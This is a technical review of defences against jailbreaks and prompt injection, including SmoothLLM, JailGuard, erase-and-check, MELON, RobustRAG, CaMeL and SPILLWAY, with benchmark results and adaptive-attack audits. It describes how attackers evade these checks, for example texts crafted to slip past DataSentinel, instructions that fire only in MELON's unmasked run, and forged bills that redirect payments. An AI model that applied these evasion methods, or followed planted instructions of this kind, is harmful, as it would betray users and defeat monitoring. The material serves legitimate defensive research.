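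SmoothLLM comes with a certificate, which rests on an assumption about how fragile attacks are. It applies to a harmful request followed by an attack string, and assumes that the jailbreak fails whenever at least *k* characters of the string change, and works otherwise. The attacks on Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, of which about 95 were the attack string. Changing 10% of the prompt means choosing 16 positions at random, and about nine of those fall in the string. If the attack breaks after eight changes, α is about 0.78, and ten copies stop it about 99% of the time. (The formula for α printed in *SmoothLLM* miscounts the ways in which the changes can fall in the string. The later paper described next has the right one.)

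In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) varied the number of characters changed in attacks on two small models and found that the attacks' success rate declined gradually rather than abruptly. On Llama 2, with characters replaced at random positions, their fitted curve for the success rate falls to 5% after about six changes and levels off at just over 1%. They therefore propose a weaker assumption, that an attack with at least *k* changed characters fails with probability at least 1 − ε. Then α is at least (1 − ε) times the chance that at least *k* changes land in the attack string.

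This is more realistic, but they estimate ε as an average across attacks. An average of 5% could mean that every attack survives in 5% of its altered copies, in which case a vote of ten copies would stop nearly all of them. It could also mean that 5% of attacks survive in every copy, and the vote would stop none of those. Someone relying on the certificate needs the survival rate for each attack, including attacks designed to survive the alterations, which Kumarappan and Mehrotra did not test.

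### What the vote stops and what it costs

With more than six copies of each prompt and characters replaced at random, SmoothLLM cut the success rate of the gibberish attacks from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. It was much less effective against PAIR, a program in which one language model keeps rewording a harmful request in fluent English until another model complies. With ten copies and 5% of characters changed, PAIR's success rate fell from 82% to 47% on Vicuna, from 50% to 25% on GPT-4 and from 76% to 12% on GPT-3.5. Gibberish attacks that Robey and colleagues designed against a simplified stand-in for the defence did no better than ordinary ones, though a direct attack on the real system might do better.

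The alterations also reduce accuracy on ordinary prompts. On PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks, Llama 2 got 76.7% right without the defence and 62.1% with ten copies and 5% of characters replaced at random positions. Guessing would get 50%. Robey and colleagues highlight a gentler setting, which uses 20 copies and changes one continuous stretch of text. Llama 2 got 70.3% with that setting.

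Vicuna's score fell from 77.4% to 66.1% when the defence used ten copies of each prompt with random replacement. If one prompt in 10,000 is a PAIR attack, the defence is worth using on Vicuna only if a successful jailbreak does at least about 3,200 times as much harm as a wrong answer to an honest question. This estimate leaves out the extra computation needed to call the model ten times, once for each copy.

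One variant is meant to avoid the loss by returning the answer to the original prompt when the vote looks safe. As the paper states the rule, a single non-jailbreak among the ten answers makes the vote look safe, so an attack would still get a harmful answer to its original prompt even if the alterations nearly always break it. The variant's reported results are about as good as the standard version's, which suggests that the code follows a different rule. A builder should check the code before copying the rule from the paper.

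### Raising an alarm when answers diverge

A checker that looks for refusals misses most prompt injections, because a hijacked model usually refuses nothing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, therefore compare what the answers say. Their system makes eight altered copies, collects the model's answers and turns each answer into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. It then computes the similarity *S*ᵢₖ between every pair of answers, where 1 means the same direction in that numerical space. Dividing answer *i*'s similarities by their total gives a profile *Q*ᵢ that adds up to 1, and the divergence between two answers is

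*D*ᵢⱼ = Σ *Q*ᵢ(*k*) × log(*Q*ᵢ(*k*) / *Q*ⱼ(*k*)), summed over all eight answers *k*.

If any pair has a divergence of 0.02 or more, JailGuard raises an alarm. It also does so if every answer is a refusal.

Suppose seven altered copies of a jailbreak still work and one is refused. If the seven harmful answers have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.6 to the refusal, the largest divergence is about 0.06, three times the threshold. SmoothLLM would follow the majority and return a harmful answer. In a case Zhang and colleagues examined, the jailbreak failed in only one of SmoothLLM's eight altered copies, so the attack got through, while JailGuard detected it.

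JailGuard has 18 kinds of alteration, eight for text and ten for images. By default, it uses three of the text alterations. It inserts small markers among the characters in about half the copies of a prompt, with five times as many in sentences that contain the most frequently repeated words, because jailbreak templates tend to repeat their key instructions. It adds punctuation to half of the remaining copies and translates the other half into another language and back. Punctuation alone seldom disrupts a long role-play. Translation disrupts more attacks, but it also changes the meaning of more harmless prompts.

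On 4,000 text attacks and 6,000 harmless prompts, JailGuard caught 86.1% of the attacks and flagged 13.8% of the harmless prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, JailGuard would raise about 1,600 false alarms for each attack it caught. The version of SmoothLLM that did best on the same data caught 45% of the attacks when used as a detector, and its false alarm rate works out at about 6%. JailGuard catches nearly twice as many attacks, but each of its alarms is slightly weaker evidence of an attack. On images, JailGuard caught 88% of attacks and flagged about 21% of harmless inputs.

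These rates may overstate how well JailGuard detects attacks. Zhang and colleagues chose the mix of alterations and the threshold using 70% of the data, then reported results on the whole dataset. They also tested an attacker who adds repeated harmless words to draw the markers away from the attack. Detection by the alterations that target repeated words fell by up to six percentage points. This attacker tries to mislead the choice of sentences to alter. An attack built to produce the same harmful answer on every copy would be harder to withstand.

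Eight copies require eight model calls, which took one to two seconds in parallel and cost about a cent at GPT-3.5 prices. Using more copies caught more attacks, up to 100% in a smaller test with 32, but also caused more false alarms. This is partly because a single divergent pair of answers triggers the alarm, and 32 answers form 496 pairs while eight form 28.

### Why harmless prompts diverge

Zhang and colleagues describe a request to suggest names for a group chat as a typical cause of false alarms. There are thousands of good answers, so the model would produce different names even if nobody altered the prompt. Requests for stories, gift ideas or slogans should cause the same problem, and people often use chatbots for these.

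A question with one right answer can also trigger the alarm. Asked whether Antarctica is at the North or South Pole, the model usually gave the same short reply, but a few altered copies of the prompt led it to state the same fact in very different words, with a divergence of 0.11. A comparison that recognised equivalent statements could fix this case but not that of the group names, which really are different. An operator could instead run the unaltered prompt a few times and raise an alarm only if the altered copies diverge more. This would require more model calls, and an attack that works only some of the time might go undetected because its answers diverge even without alteration.

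The opposite error occurs when the model treats a harmful request as harmless. Zhang and colleagues looked at the attacks that no single alteration could expose and found that most asked for mildly harmful help, which the model gave for every copy of the prompt. Because the answers agree, comparing them does not reveal the attack.

### Gentler alterations

Adding random typing errors to prompts hurts honest users because it makes their prompts harder to understand. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, instead use seven kinds of rewrite that mostly keep the meaning. The model corrects the spelling, changes the tense, swaps in synonyms, translates, summarises, paraphrases or reformats the prompt. A small trained network chooses which rewrites to use for each prompt, and a majority vote then decides among the answers.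 Training rewards the network when the model refuses attacks and answers ordinary prompts correctly.

Correcting the spelling tends to destroy a gibberish string but leave a well-written question almost unchanged. For fluent attacks, Ji and colleagues rely more on summarising, which may remove the fictional story around a harmful request, but in the example they print, the summary kept both the story and the request. They report strong results against both gibberish and fluent attacks, but their method shares a weakness with plain paraphrasing, because a faithful rewrite of a harmful request keeps its harmful meaning.

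*Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024) describes a method that hides random words in a prompt and asks the same model to fill the gaps before answering. It repeats this on several copies of the prompt and takes a vote on the answers. The restored prompt reads more naturally than one full of typing errors. On a news-classification task, the method improved accuracy under attack by 19.7% over the next-best defence, but lost 1.2% on clean text. A role-play prompt may also be easy to restore, because most of the hidden words can be guessed from the visible ones.

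*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) introduced erase-and-check, which alters the prompt but does not compare the model's answers. It deletes tokens from the end one at a time, up to a limit *d*, runs a safety filter on the original prompt and every shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker adds at most *d* tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of these versions must be the request alone. Erase-and-check therefore catches these attacks at least as often as the filter catches harmful requests with nothing added, which was 92% for one filter and 99% for another.

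The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, and every extra version adds another chance of one. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, checking 21 versions would flag 19% of harmless prompts. The real figure should be lower because the versions share most of their words, but accuracy on safe prompts still falls as *d* grows. Long prompts also take a long time to check.

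### An audit with fluent jailbreaks

All these defences rely on an attack being fragile, or sitting in a part of the prompt that the system can remove. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, audited six defences to see what happens when neither is true. They collected 100 fluent jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit and GitHub, and ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They tested five of the defences on these prompts, and tested the sixth, which monitors whole conversations, separately.

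Before looking at the results, the auditors wrote down how they expected each defence to perform if its assumption failed. Changing characters or paraphrasing would leave attack success at or above the undefended rate. Erase-and-check would perform equally well however much it deleted, self-denoising would rebuild the attack, and a perplexity filter would detect almost nothing.

| Defence | Mean attack success, six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Models with more successes than undefended |
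|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 24% | 56% | – |
| SmoothLLM | 15.2% | 38% | 49% | 2 |
| Paraphrase voting (semantic smoothing) | 16.0% | 32% | 62.5% | 3 |
| Self-denoising | 10.7% | 36% | 28% | 1 |
| Erase-and-check | 13.2% | 20% | 43% | 3 |
| Perplexity filter | 11.5% | 11% | 52% | 2 |

Most of the predictions held. Erase-and-check had the same success rate whether it deleted up to 10% or up to 50% of the prompt, and the perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 records. Self-denoising fits less well, because it halved the attacks' success on Granite, a drop far too large to be chance. The 28-point fall on Granite is twice as large as the 14-point rise on Phi-4 under SmoothLLM, which Pratap and colleagues treat as the largest effect in these tests.

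In 11 of the 30 pairs of model and defence, attacks succeeded more often than with no defence. The auditors suggest that typing errors can make a borderline model answer a prompt it would otherwise refuse. That is plausible, but the evidence that defences cause harm is weak. Five of the 11 pairs involve erase-and-check or the perplexity filter, which can only block prompts, so they can't make a model answer something it would have refused. Yet the attack success rate against DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% (of 100 attacks) with no defence to 11% with erase-and-check. Chance alone would rarely produce that difference, so the two runs probably differed in some other way.

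The perplexity results also suggest that the defence may not have caused the rise in the success rate on Phi-4 under SmoothLLM. The perplexity detector never fired, yet the success rate on Phi-4 fell from 24% to 11%, a change almost as large as that rise. A second rule in the filter screened out some prompts, which may explain part of the fall, but filtering cannot explain the increase on Gemma 4 from 0% to 5%. The *p*-value for the SmoothLLM rise was about 0.03, without adjustment for making 30 comparisons.

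With 100 prompts per model, the rates are imprecise. A result of 24 successes is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 33%. Four of the six models also refused every prompt even without a defence, so no defence could improve their results, and the averages mostly reflect Phi-4 and Granite. The results do support the more modest conclusion that none of the five defences reliably protected both Phi-4 and Granite against fluent jailbreaks, and that switching to one of the other four models would have helped more than adding any of the defences.

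That advantage may not last against new attacks. The prompts were already circulating publicly, so developers may have trained their models to refuse them. In the separate test, the attacker spread a harmful request over four turns of conversation. The attack succeeded 75.7% of the time against DeepSeek-R1, which had refused all 100 single prompts when undefended, and 42.1% of the time on average across the six models. The monitor flagged 12% of the conversations in which the attack succeeded and 15% of the others, so its flags did not help identify successful attacks. The test provides little evidence about the monitor's original design, for which its inventors reported a 93% success rate, because Pratap and colleagues had to supply their own rule for when the monitor should stop a conversation and had no undefended run for comparison.

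Llama Guard 3, an automated judge, labelled which answers were jailbreaks, and three people checked a sample of its labels. A judge can make different errors with different defences. Robey and colleagues noticed that models often responded to heavily scrambled prompts by saying that they contained unrelated words, and that several judges counted those responses as jailbreaks. Such errors would make SmoothLLM look worse than it is, though Llama Guard may be less prone to them than a search for refusal phrases.

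The audit also didn't measure how often the defences made models refuse harmless prompts. Self-denoising had the lowest average, 10.7%, which may be because it stops more attacks or because it makes Granite refuse more prompts of every kind. Someone considering it for a model like Granite would need to test it on ordinary prompts too, and to count failed runs, since 43 of the 600 ended in errors.

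## Letting an agent read the input and checking what it does

A chatbot can answer ten altered copies of a prompt and discard nine answers, but an agent that runs ten times may send ten emails. Its output includes tool calls, which trigger actions in outside software, such as sending a message or moving money. The extra runs therefore have to stop before their tool calls take effect. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes a defence that repeats steps without letting the repeats have side effects. In *VIGIL*, the agent tries out possible actions in a sandbox, and a model checks them against the user's request before the system commits to one. Between 8% and 12% of attacks through tool descriptions, tool results and error messages still succeeded against this defence.

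Agents' runs also differ when nothing is wrong. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made its models as repeatable as the settings allowed and still saw occasional variation, mainly because providers may send the same request to different machines. One run may look up two hotels at once while another looks them up one after the other. By the fifth step the runs may be on different parts of the task, so a vote on the fifth action could compare unrelated actions.

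*PlanGuard* (2026) argues that deleting files or transferring money without permission carries a much higher risk of irreversible damage than misleading text does. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer but may not find out about an agent's transfer until the money has gone.

### Running the agent without its task

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, use a second run to find out what caused an action. If the agent would send an email even without knowing what its user wanted, the instruction to send it probably came from something the agent read. The system works as follows:

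1. The agent works on the user's task as usual and proposes its next tool call.
2. The same model receives everything the tools have returned so far, but a neutral request replaces the user's task. It asks the model to summarise the material and follow any instructions in it.
3. The system records the tool calls that this masked run proposes, without carrying them out.
4. If the normal run's call closely matches any recorded call, the system stops the agent before the call takes effect.

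Here the warning sign is agreement between the two runs, whereas in the consistency checks for images and prompts it was disagreement. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the day's emails, and one of them contains an instruction to send bank details to a stranger. If the attack works, both runs propose the same message to the stranger. Without the planted instruction, the masked run should write a summary and propose no action.

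The system keeps the masked run's calls from earlier steps because the normal run may do some of the user's work before it reaches the planted task, while the masked run has no other work to do. It counts two calls as a match if their similarity in meaning, measured much as JailGuard does for answers, is above 0.8. For emails it compares only the recipients, and for payments only the recipient and the amount. When Zhu and colleagues compared the model's whole responses instead of just the tool calls, attack success rose from 1% to 17%.

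They also considered raising an alarm whenever the masked run proposed any call. But many planted instructions don't affect the normal run, and stopping it in those cases would interrupt an agent that was still doing its job.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON cut average attack success over four kinds of attack from 16% to 0.24%. Against the most effective kind, it cut the rate from 51% to 1%. When nobody attacked, MELON lowered the share of tasks the agent completed from 80% to 68%. Under the most effective attack, it lowered that share from 54% to 33%, because an alarm ends the whole task. The second run roughly doubles the cost of using the model, though both runs can happen at the same time. If one task in 10,000 contains an attack of the most effective kind, MELON is worth using only if a hijacked agent does at least about 2,500 times as much harm as a failed task, which is close to the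 figure for PISanitizer.

### Paying a bill

MELON raised false alarms on 9% of harmless tasks. In one of them, the user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the bill included instructions for a bank transfer to a particular account. The agent proposed the transfer in the normal run because the user had asked it to pay the bill, and in the masked run because of the instructions in the bill. The calls matched, so MELON stopped the payment.

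Zhu and colleagues argue that all their false alarms point to real security risks, because the users had told the agent to follow outside instructions without checking them. That is fair for another of their examples, where the user tells the agent to do everything on a web page's to-do list. It is less convincing for the bill, since most bills have to say where to send the money.

GPT-4o completed 12 fewer of the 97 tasks with MELON than without it. Zhu and colleagues counted nine false alarms, so at least three of the losses had some other cause, perhaps ordinary variation between runs.

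*MELON* also offers a guarantee for a version with *n* masked runs, each using a different neutral request. If the average similarity for harmless actions is μ and the alarm threshold is θ, the chance of a false alarm is at most

exp(−2*n*(θ − μ)²).

With 100 runs, μ = 0.3 and θ = 0.5, the bound is about 1 in 3,000. But it holds only if the runs' errors are independent. If every neutral request tells the model to follow the instructions it finds, nearly every run will make the same error and propose paying the bill.

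The opposite error, missing an attack, occurs mostly when the attack needs no tool call. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that got past MELON across three models. Of these, 73% achieved their aim through the agent's text, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive.

Other teams have had worse results with MELON. He and colleagues found that 10.5% of attacks on Llama 3.3 70B succeeded with MELON, compared with 15.5% without a defence. Zhu and colleagues had reported 1.3% with MELON on the same model, though with a partly different set of attacks. Attacks that He and colleagues designed specifically against MELON succeeded in 82% of test cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

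He and colleagues built an alternative that keeps the user's task in the second run but has a model rewrite the document's commands as reports. For example, an order to send a file becomes a statement that the text says someone should send it. The system allows a tool call from the first run only if the second run proposes an equivalent one. The second run should still propose a payment that the user requested, but it should not propose emailing a stranger because of a planted request. To keep the runs from diverging, each step of the second run starts from the first run's actual history of actions.

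None of their fixed attacks succeeded against this defence. With it, the share of harmless tasks completed rose from 58% to 67% for Gemini but fell from 60% to 54% for Llama. Llama's drop was largest on travel tasks, which can need 18 tool calls, and He and colleagues attribute it to variation between runs.

However, the tests left out cases where the user lets a document decide what the attacker wants to control. If a bill is forged, for example, the user did ask the agent to pay it, so a payment to the forger's account would probably survive the second run too.

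### One answer per document

An agent looking up a fact often has several documents to compare. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search finds passages relevant to a question, and a language model answers from them. The usual method puts all the passages in one prompt, so a single planted passage can control the answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, have the model answer from each passage separately and then combine the answers. If a planted passage tells the model to ignore all other sources, that instruction can't change the answers the model gives from the other passages.

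For multiple-choice questions, their system, RobustRAG, takes a vote. Suppose it uses ten passages and an attacker plants *k* of them, pushing out *k* genuine ones. Let *v*₁ be the number of votes that the remaining genuine passages give the leading option, and *v*₂ the number they give the runner-up. The attacker can add at most *k* votes to the runner-up, so the winner cannot change if

*v*₁ − *v*₂ > *k*.

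With one planted passage and nine genuine ones, a vote of six to two is safe.

Free-text answers need another step, because "Everest" and "the highest is Mount Everest" should count as the same answer. RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one, so an answer that repeats a keyword still adds only one to its count. It then keeps the keywords whose counts reach a threshold and asks the model to answer the question using only those.

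Suppose the threshold is two and the attacker controls one passage. Words that appear in two or more genuine answers are always kept, and words that appear in none are always dropped, so the attacker can affect only words that appear in exactly one. To check the guarantee, the evaluators try every combination of those words and see whether the model always answers correctly. If there are more than 15 such words, they skip this check and count the question as unprotected.

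Using Mistral-7B and ten passages, one of them planted, the system guaranteed the right answer to 38% of short-answer questions in one collection. Without an attack, it got 71% right, compared with 69% for the usual method. On multiple-choice questions, it got 81% right without an attack and guaranteed 71% with one planted passage. Each figure comes from 100 questions, so it could be off by almost ten points, and newer models would give different results. When Xiang and colleagues ran real attacks with one planted passage, at most 15% produced the attacker's answer. The system runs the model separately on each of the ten passages, but answering took only 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as usual because each run reads so little text.

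The guarantee no longer holds when half the passages are planted, which matters if an attacker can publish many pages that rank highly in a search. The method also doesn't yet handle questions whose answers combine facts from several passages. It offers little help with the unpaid bill, because there is only one bill and no other documents to override the account number printed on it.

### Limiting what a misled agent can do

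A designer can instead assume that the agent will sometimes be misled and restrict what it can do when that happens. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced one such design, CaMeL, in 2025. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. A second model reads the untrusted documents but can only fill in values the program needs, such as an amount or an address. Each value carries a tag recording where it came from and who may read it, and the system checks the tags before every tool call.

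A sentence planted in a bill therefore can't add a step to the program, but it can still change a value, such as the account number. The tags are meant to catch such changes.

Planning everything in advance makes the agent less useful. In He and colleagues' tests, no attack succeeded against CaMeL, but Gemini completed only 38% of harmless tasks with it, compared with 58% without a defence. Under attack, the average task took 165 seconds instead of 11.

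Most AgentDojo tasks are also unusually easy to plan. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. They wrote 60 tasks that all require such a change and include helpful third-party instructions, such as a request to log in before paying. Agents using CaMeL or other defences that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer of these tasks than an undefended agent. Good results on AgentDojo may therefore overstate how useful such defences are in practice.

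### Following one payment through SPILLWAY

*SPILLWAY* works without the plan and mainly checks where each action would send something. It relies on how tools return data. An email tool returns the sender in a typed field, which its developer has reserved for an address, and the message as free text. A banking tool also returns the recipient of a past transaction in a typed field. An attacker can write anything in the body of an email but usually cannot choose what appears in the record of the user's past payments.

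Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the December bill, and the agent proposes a transfer to an account. The system checks the account number as follows:

1. If the user gave the number in the request, the destination is acceptable.
2. If not, the system looks for the number in the typed fields returned by tools that only read data. The number passes if it is there, for example as the recipient of last month's payment, and does not also appear in free text.
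3. If it fails, a few fixed rules may still admit it, for example when it belongs to a contact the user named.
4. If no rule applies, a language model running locally judges the refused payment. It has to agree both that the request implies this recipient and that the user asked for this action.

The first two checks are lookups that don't use a language model, so clever wording can't change their results. An account number that appears only in the text of a forged bill fails both.

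Unfortunately, an account number that appears only in the text of a genuine bill does too, so an honest payment may depend on the judge, which can make mistakes. In one test, the judge approved a transfer to the attacker's account because the user had asked the agent to pay a bill.

SPILLWAY therefore adds a sanitiser that uses fixed rules, whereas CommandSans uses a trained model to find instructions. The sanitiser removes forged turns of conversation, claims that a payee's account has changed, and text that addresses the agent about its task. The system keeps a record of the removed text and never sends the judge a destination that appears in it. With the sanitiser on, the attacker's account in that test was in the removed text, so the judge could not approve it.

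A more careful forger could print a different account number on an otherwise ordinary bill, without mentioning a change or addressing the agent. The published rules would not clearly separate that bill from a genuine one, so the judge would have to decide. An attacker might also block a genuine payment by planting an instruction that contains the supplier's real account number. The number would then appear in removed free text, so it would fail the second check and never reach the judge. Unless the user had typed the number or a fixed rule covered it, the supplier would not get paid.

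### Results in the standard test

*SPILLWAY* reports tests of three language models on AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, giving 12 combinations, or cells. The percentages in the table are averages over these cells. An attack counted as successful if it sent something to a destination that the user had never named. Three of the rival defences in the table are new to this report. In Progent, a model writes rules for which tools the agent may use. DRIFT checks each tool call against a plan, and ROPE has a model decide which sources each request may draw on.

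| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success rate | Cells with a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 41.7% | 30.5% | 12 |
| SPILLWAY | 52.2% | 47.4% | 0% | 0 |
| MELON | 52.6% | 31.4% | 9.4% | 10 |
| Progent | 43.7% | 37.1% | 3.1% | 11 |
| DRIFT | 46.0% | 45.3% | 1.6% | 7 |
| ROPE | 39.5% | 34.5% | 0.5% | 3 |

The zero covers 2,847 attacked tasks. If those were independent trials, the true rate would be at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. They aren't independent, because every attack used the same template and the same few malicious goals recur across tasks.

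MELON's results depend heavily on the model. On Qwen3 8B, a small model, attacks on the workplace chat tasks succeeded 46% of the time with MELON and 45% without it. The model also completed almost as many harmless tasks with MELON as without it, which suggests that MELON rarely raised an alarm. A small model may follow planted instructions too erratically for its two runs to match. The testers also replaced the software that MELON uses to measure similarity, which could have made matches rarer.

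MELON, Progent and DRIFT added between 2.2 and 13.6 calls to the agent's model per harmless task with Qwen3 8B, depending on the defence and the kind of task. SPILLWAY added less than one call, even counting its judge, and less than half a second.

With SPILLWAY, the success rate on harmless tasks was 1.8 percentage points lower on average, which could be due to chance. If the drop is real and one task in 10,000 contains an attack like those tested, the system is worth using when a hijacked agent does more than about 600 times as much harm as a failed task.

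### What the zero leaves out

One of the sanitiser's rules matches the template that AgentDojo uses to mark its planted instructions. A real attacker has no reason to use that template, so the rule makes SPILLWAY look better in this test than it would elsewhere. The result of zero successful attacks doesn't depend on the rule, because with Qwen3 8B the destination check stopped every attack even without the sanitiser or the judge's power to reverse refusals. But adding the sanitiser to that check raised the completion rate for attacked tasks by about 10 percentage points in both chat and travel, and some of that gain may come from the template rule.

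Attacks with other wording give a better idea of what to expect. The developers tried 389 planted instructions that a program had optimised against Progent, and none succeeded. However, they had added two rules after earlier versions let a few of these through, and had used four of the 389 as examples while writing those rules. Of 144 attacks from a separate set, optimised against DRIFT, about 1.4% succeeded. An attacker program trained by trial and error succeeded 0.6% of the time on average. All of these were static tests, because nobody had optimised the attacks against SPILLWAY itself.

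The guarantee covers destinations only, so it doesn't stop an attacker from getting harmful content sent to a legitimate recipient. A planted instruction could have the agent post a malicious link in the team's own chat channel or give a colleague false bank details. The guarantee also doesn't cover the agent's written answers to its user, which most of the attacks that got past MELON relied on.

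It also relies on attackers writing only free text, but anyone who sends an email from their own account controls its sender field. The developers tested this with 126 attacks. None succeeded, but only one had succeeded against the undefended agent. On its own, the destination check refused that one because the planted text repeated the attacker's address. With the sanitiser on as well, the agent never tried to send the email. If an attacker asked for the sales forecast in reply, without giving an address, the reply would pass the destination check because the sender's address is in a typed field. Stopping it would depend on the sanitiser recognising the request.

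The developers did not run CaMeL, so the tests don't show whether its stricter tracking would stop attacks that SPILLWAY misses. Operators who use SPILLWAY with other tools must also declare which fields hold identities and which arguments are destinations. If someone marks a free-text notes field as an identity, any account number an attacker writes there may count as trusted.

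## Testing the defence against an attacker who knows it

SPILLWAY's developers tested it only with attacks not designed to beat it, and such tests can miss most of a system's weakness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) ran AgentDojo's standard attack on GPT-5 Mini in 80 test cases, and the attack never succeeded. When a program kept rewriting the planted text in response to what the model did, the attack succeeded in 75% of the cases.

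### The procedure

A tester can run an adaptive test in six steps:

1. Run the defence on harmless inputs and set its threshold to a false alarm rate that users would accept. Keep that threshold for the rest of the test.
2. Write down what the attacker knows, such as the method, the code or the trained parameters. Also write down what the attacker sees after each attempt, such as an alarm, an answer or only whether the attack worked.
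3. Attack the whole system with every layer switched on, and count an attempt as a success only if it achieves the attacker's goal.
4. Search for attacks with the defence in place, so that its reactions determine which attempts the search keeps and improves.
5. Pay skilled people to attack the same system.
6. Report how many ordinary tasks the system completes at the chosen threshold, next to the attack success rate and the number of attempts allowed.

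Without a fixed threshold, a defence can look secure only because it refuses more. Some defences refuse more during an attack even when the threshold is fixed. *APEX* (2026) reports that a defence called StackOne rejected more of the agent's work under adaptive attack, which reduced both successful attacks and completed tasks. The tester should therefore measure utility both with and without an attack.

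Attacking the layers one at a time can overstate the danger, because an input that evades the detector may no longer work on the model, as often happened in the email contest. Leaving the defence out of the search can understate it. Carlini and Wagner beat the most resistant of the ten image detectors they tested only after they changed what their search minimised.

A test like this can show that a defence is broken, but not that it is secure. The adaptive attacks that Li and colleagues wrote by hand for the tasks in *AgentDyn* raised the success rate against GPT-5 Mini only from 0.4% to 2.1%, and they concluded that attacks were lagging behind defences. The search that reached 75% on the same model used different tasks and made up to 800 attempts at each, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But the gap is wide enough that the failure of a few hand-written attacks shouldn't be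 taken as evidence that a defence is secure.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences. Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching (which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text) and RPO (which adds an optimised safety instruction) change the prompt. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign train the model. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that reject what they flag. DataSentinel and MELON run a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

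Every attack followed the same loop. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores them against the defended system, keeps the most promising and uses them to propose more. Four kinds of attacker ran this loop:

- A gradient attack used the model's internal calculations to choose tokens. Nasr and colleagues consider such attacks unreliable on language models and used this one only against RPO.
- A reinforcement-learning attack trained a language model to write better attacks. For each case the model had 32 sessions of five attempts, and the training favoured whatever scored well.
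- A search attack had one language model rewrite earlier attempts while another rated the results from 1 to 10. The ratings matter because a bare "failed" tells the search nothing about which failure came closest.
- More than 500 people entered a contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens.

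An automated attack can optimise for the wrong thing when its score is imperfect. Against StruQ, the trained attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, although this revealed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

The table shows results for the search attack on AgentDojo. The utility figures cover all 97 ordinary tasks, and the attack figures cover the 80 chosen cases. AgentDojo's standard attack scored 0% on GPT-5 Mini in every row.

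| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Standard attack (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Search attack (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Search attack (GPT-5 Mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
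| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The defences that train the model did no better. The reinforcement-learning attack beat Circuit Breakers and StruQ in every case and RPO's safety instruction in 98%. The Meta SecAlign paper had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search attack succeeded in 96% of cases.

Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the 12 defences by these rates. They mostly kept each defence's original benchmark and picked whichever attack they expected to work best against that defence. Even the rows in the table aren't directly comparable, because nobody had set the filters to the same false alarm rate.

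People were still better attackers than the search program. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. Success rates per submission are less informative. For five of six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard than without it, although a filter that only blocks text can't make an agent easier to hijack. The scoring may explain this, since it rewarded contestants for resubmitting shorter versions of an attack that already worked.

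### Filters and hidden checks

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search beat three of the four filters in at least 90% of cases and the fourth, PIGuard, in 71%. The successful texts often looked like routine office procedure. A filter that flagged them would also flag many genuine notes, and the filters' false alarms were already a problem. PIGuard resisted best, but with it the agent completed 39% of ordinary tasks instead of 74%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if it were tuned to a false alarm rate that users would accept.

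Before the main model reads a text, DataSentinel gives it to a second language model, which is told to repeat a secret key and ignore the text. The system accepts the text if the second model repeats the key. Otherwise, the text has presumably overridden the second model's instructions, and the system rejects it. An attacker therefore needs a text that diverts the main model but still lets the second model repeat the key.

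Nasr and colleagues tested the DataSentinel defence by trying to make a model check a text for spam when it was supposed to judge the text's sentiment, and the reverse. Their trained attacker found texts that redefined the task without openly cancelling it. These texts got past DataSentinel every time, and the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. The attacker's early attempts all failed. It then had a few partial successes and improved quickly, so a tester who stopped early would have reported that DataSentinel worked.

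MELON relies on the attacker not knowing about its second run, in which the agent reads the same material without the user's task. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search program succeeded in 76% of cases without information about MELON, because some of the texts it found happened to trigger the action only in the normal run. It succeeded in 95% of cases once it had MELON's paper and code, which it used to write instructions that applied to only one of the two runs.

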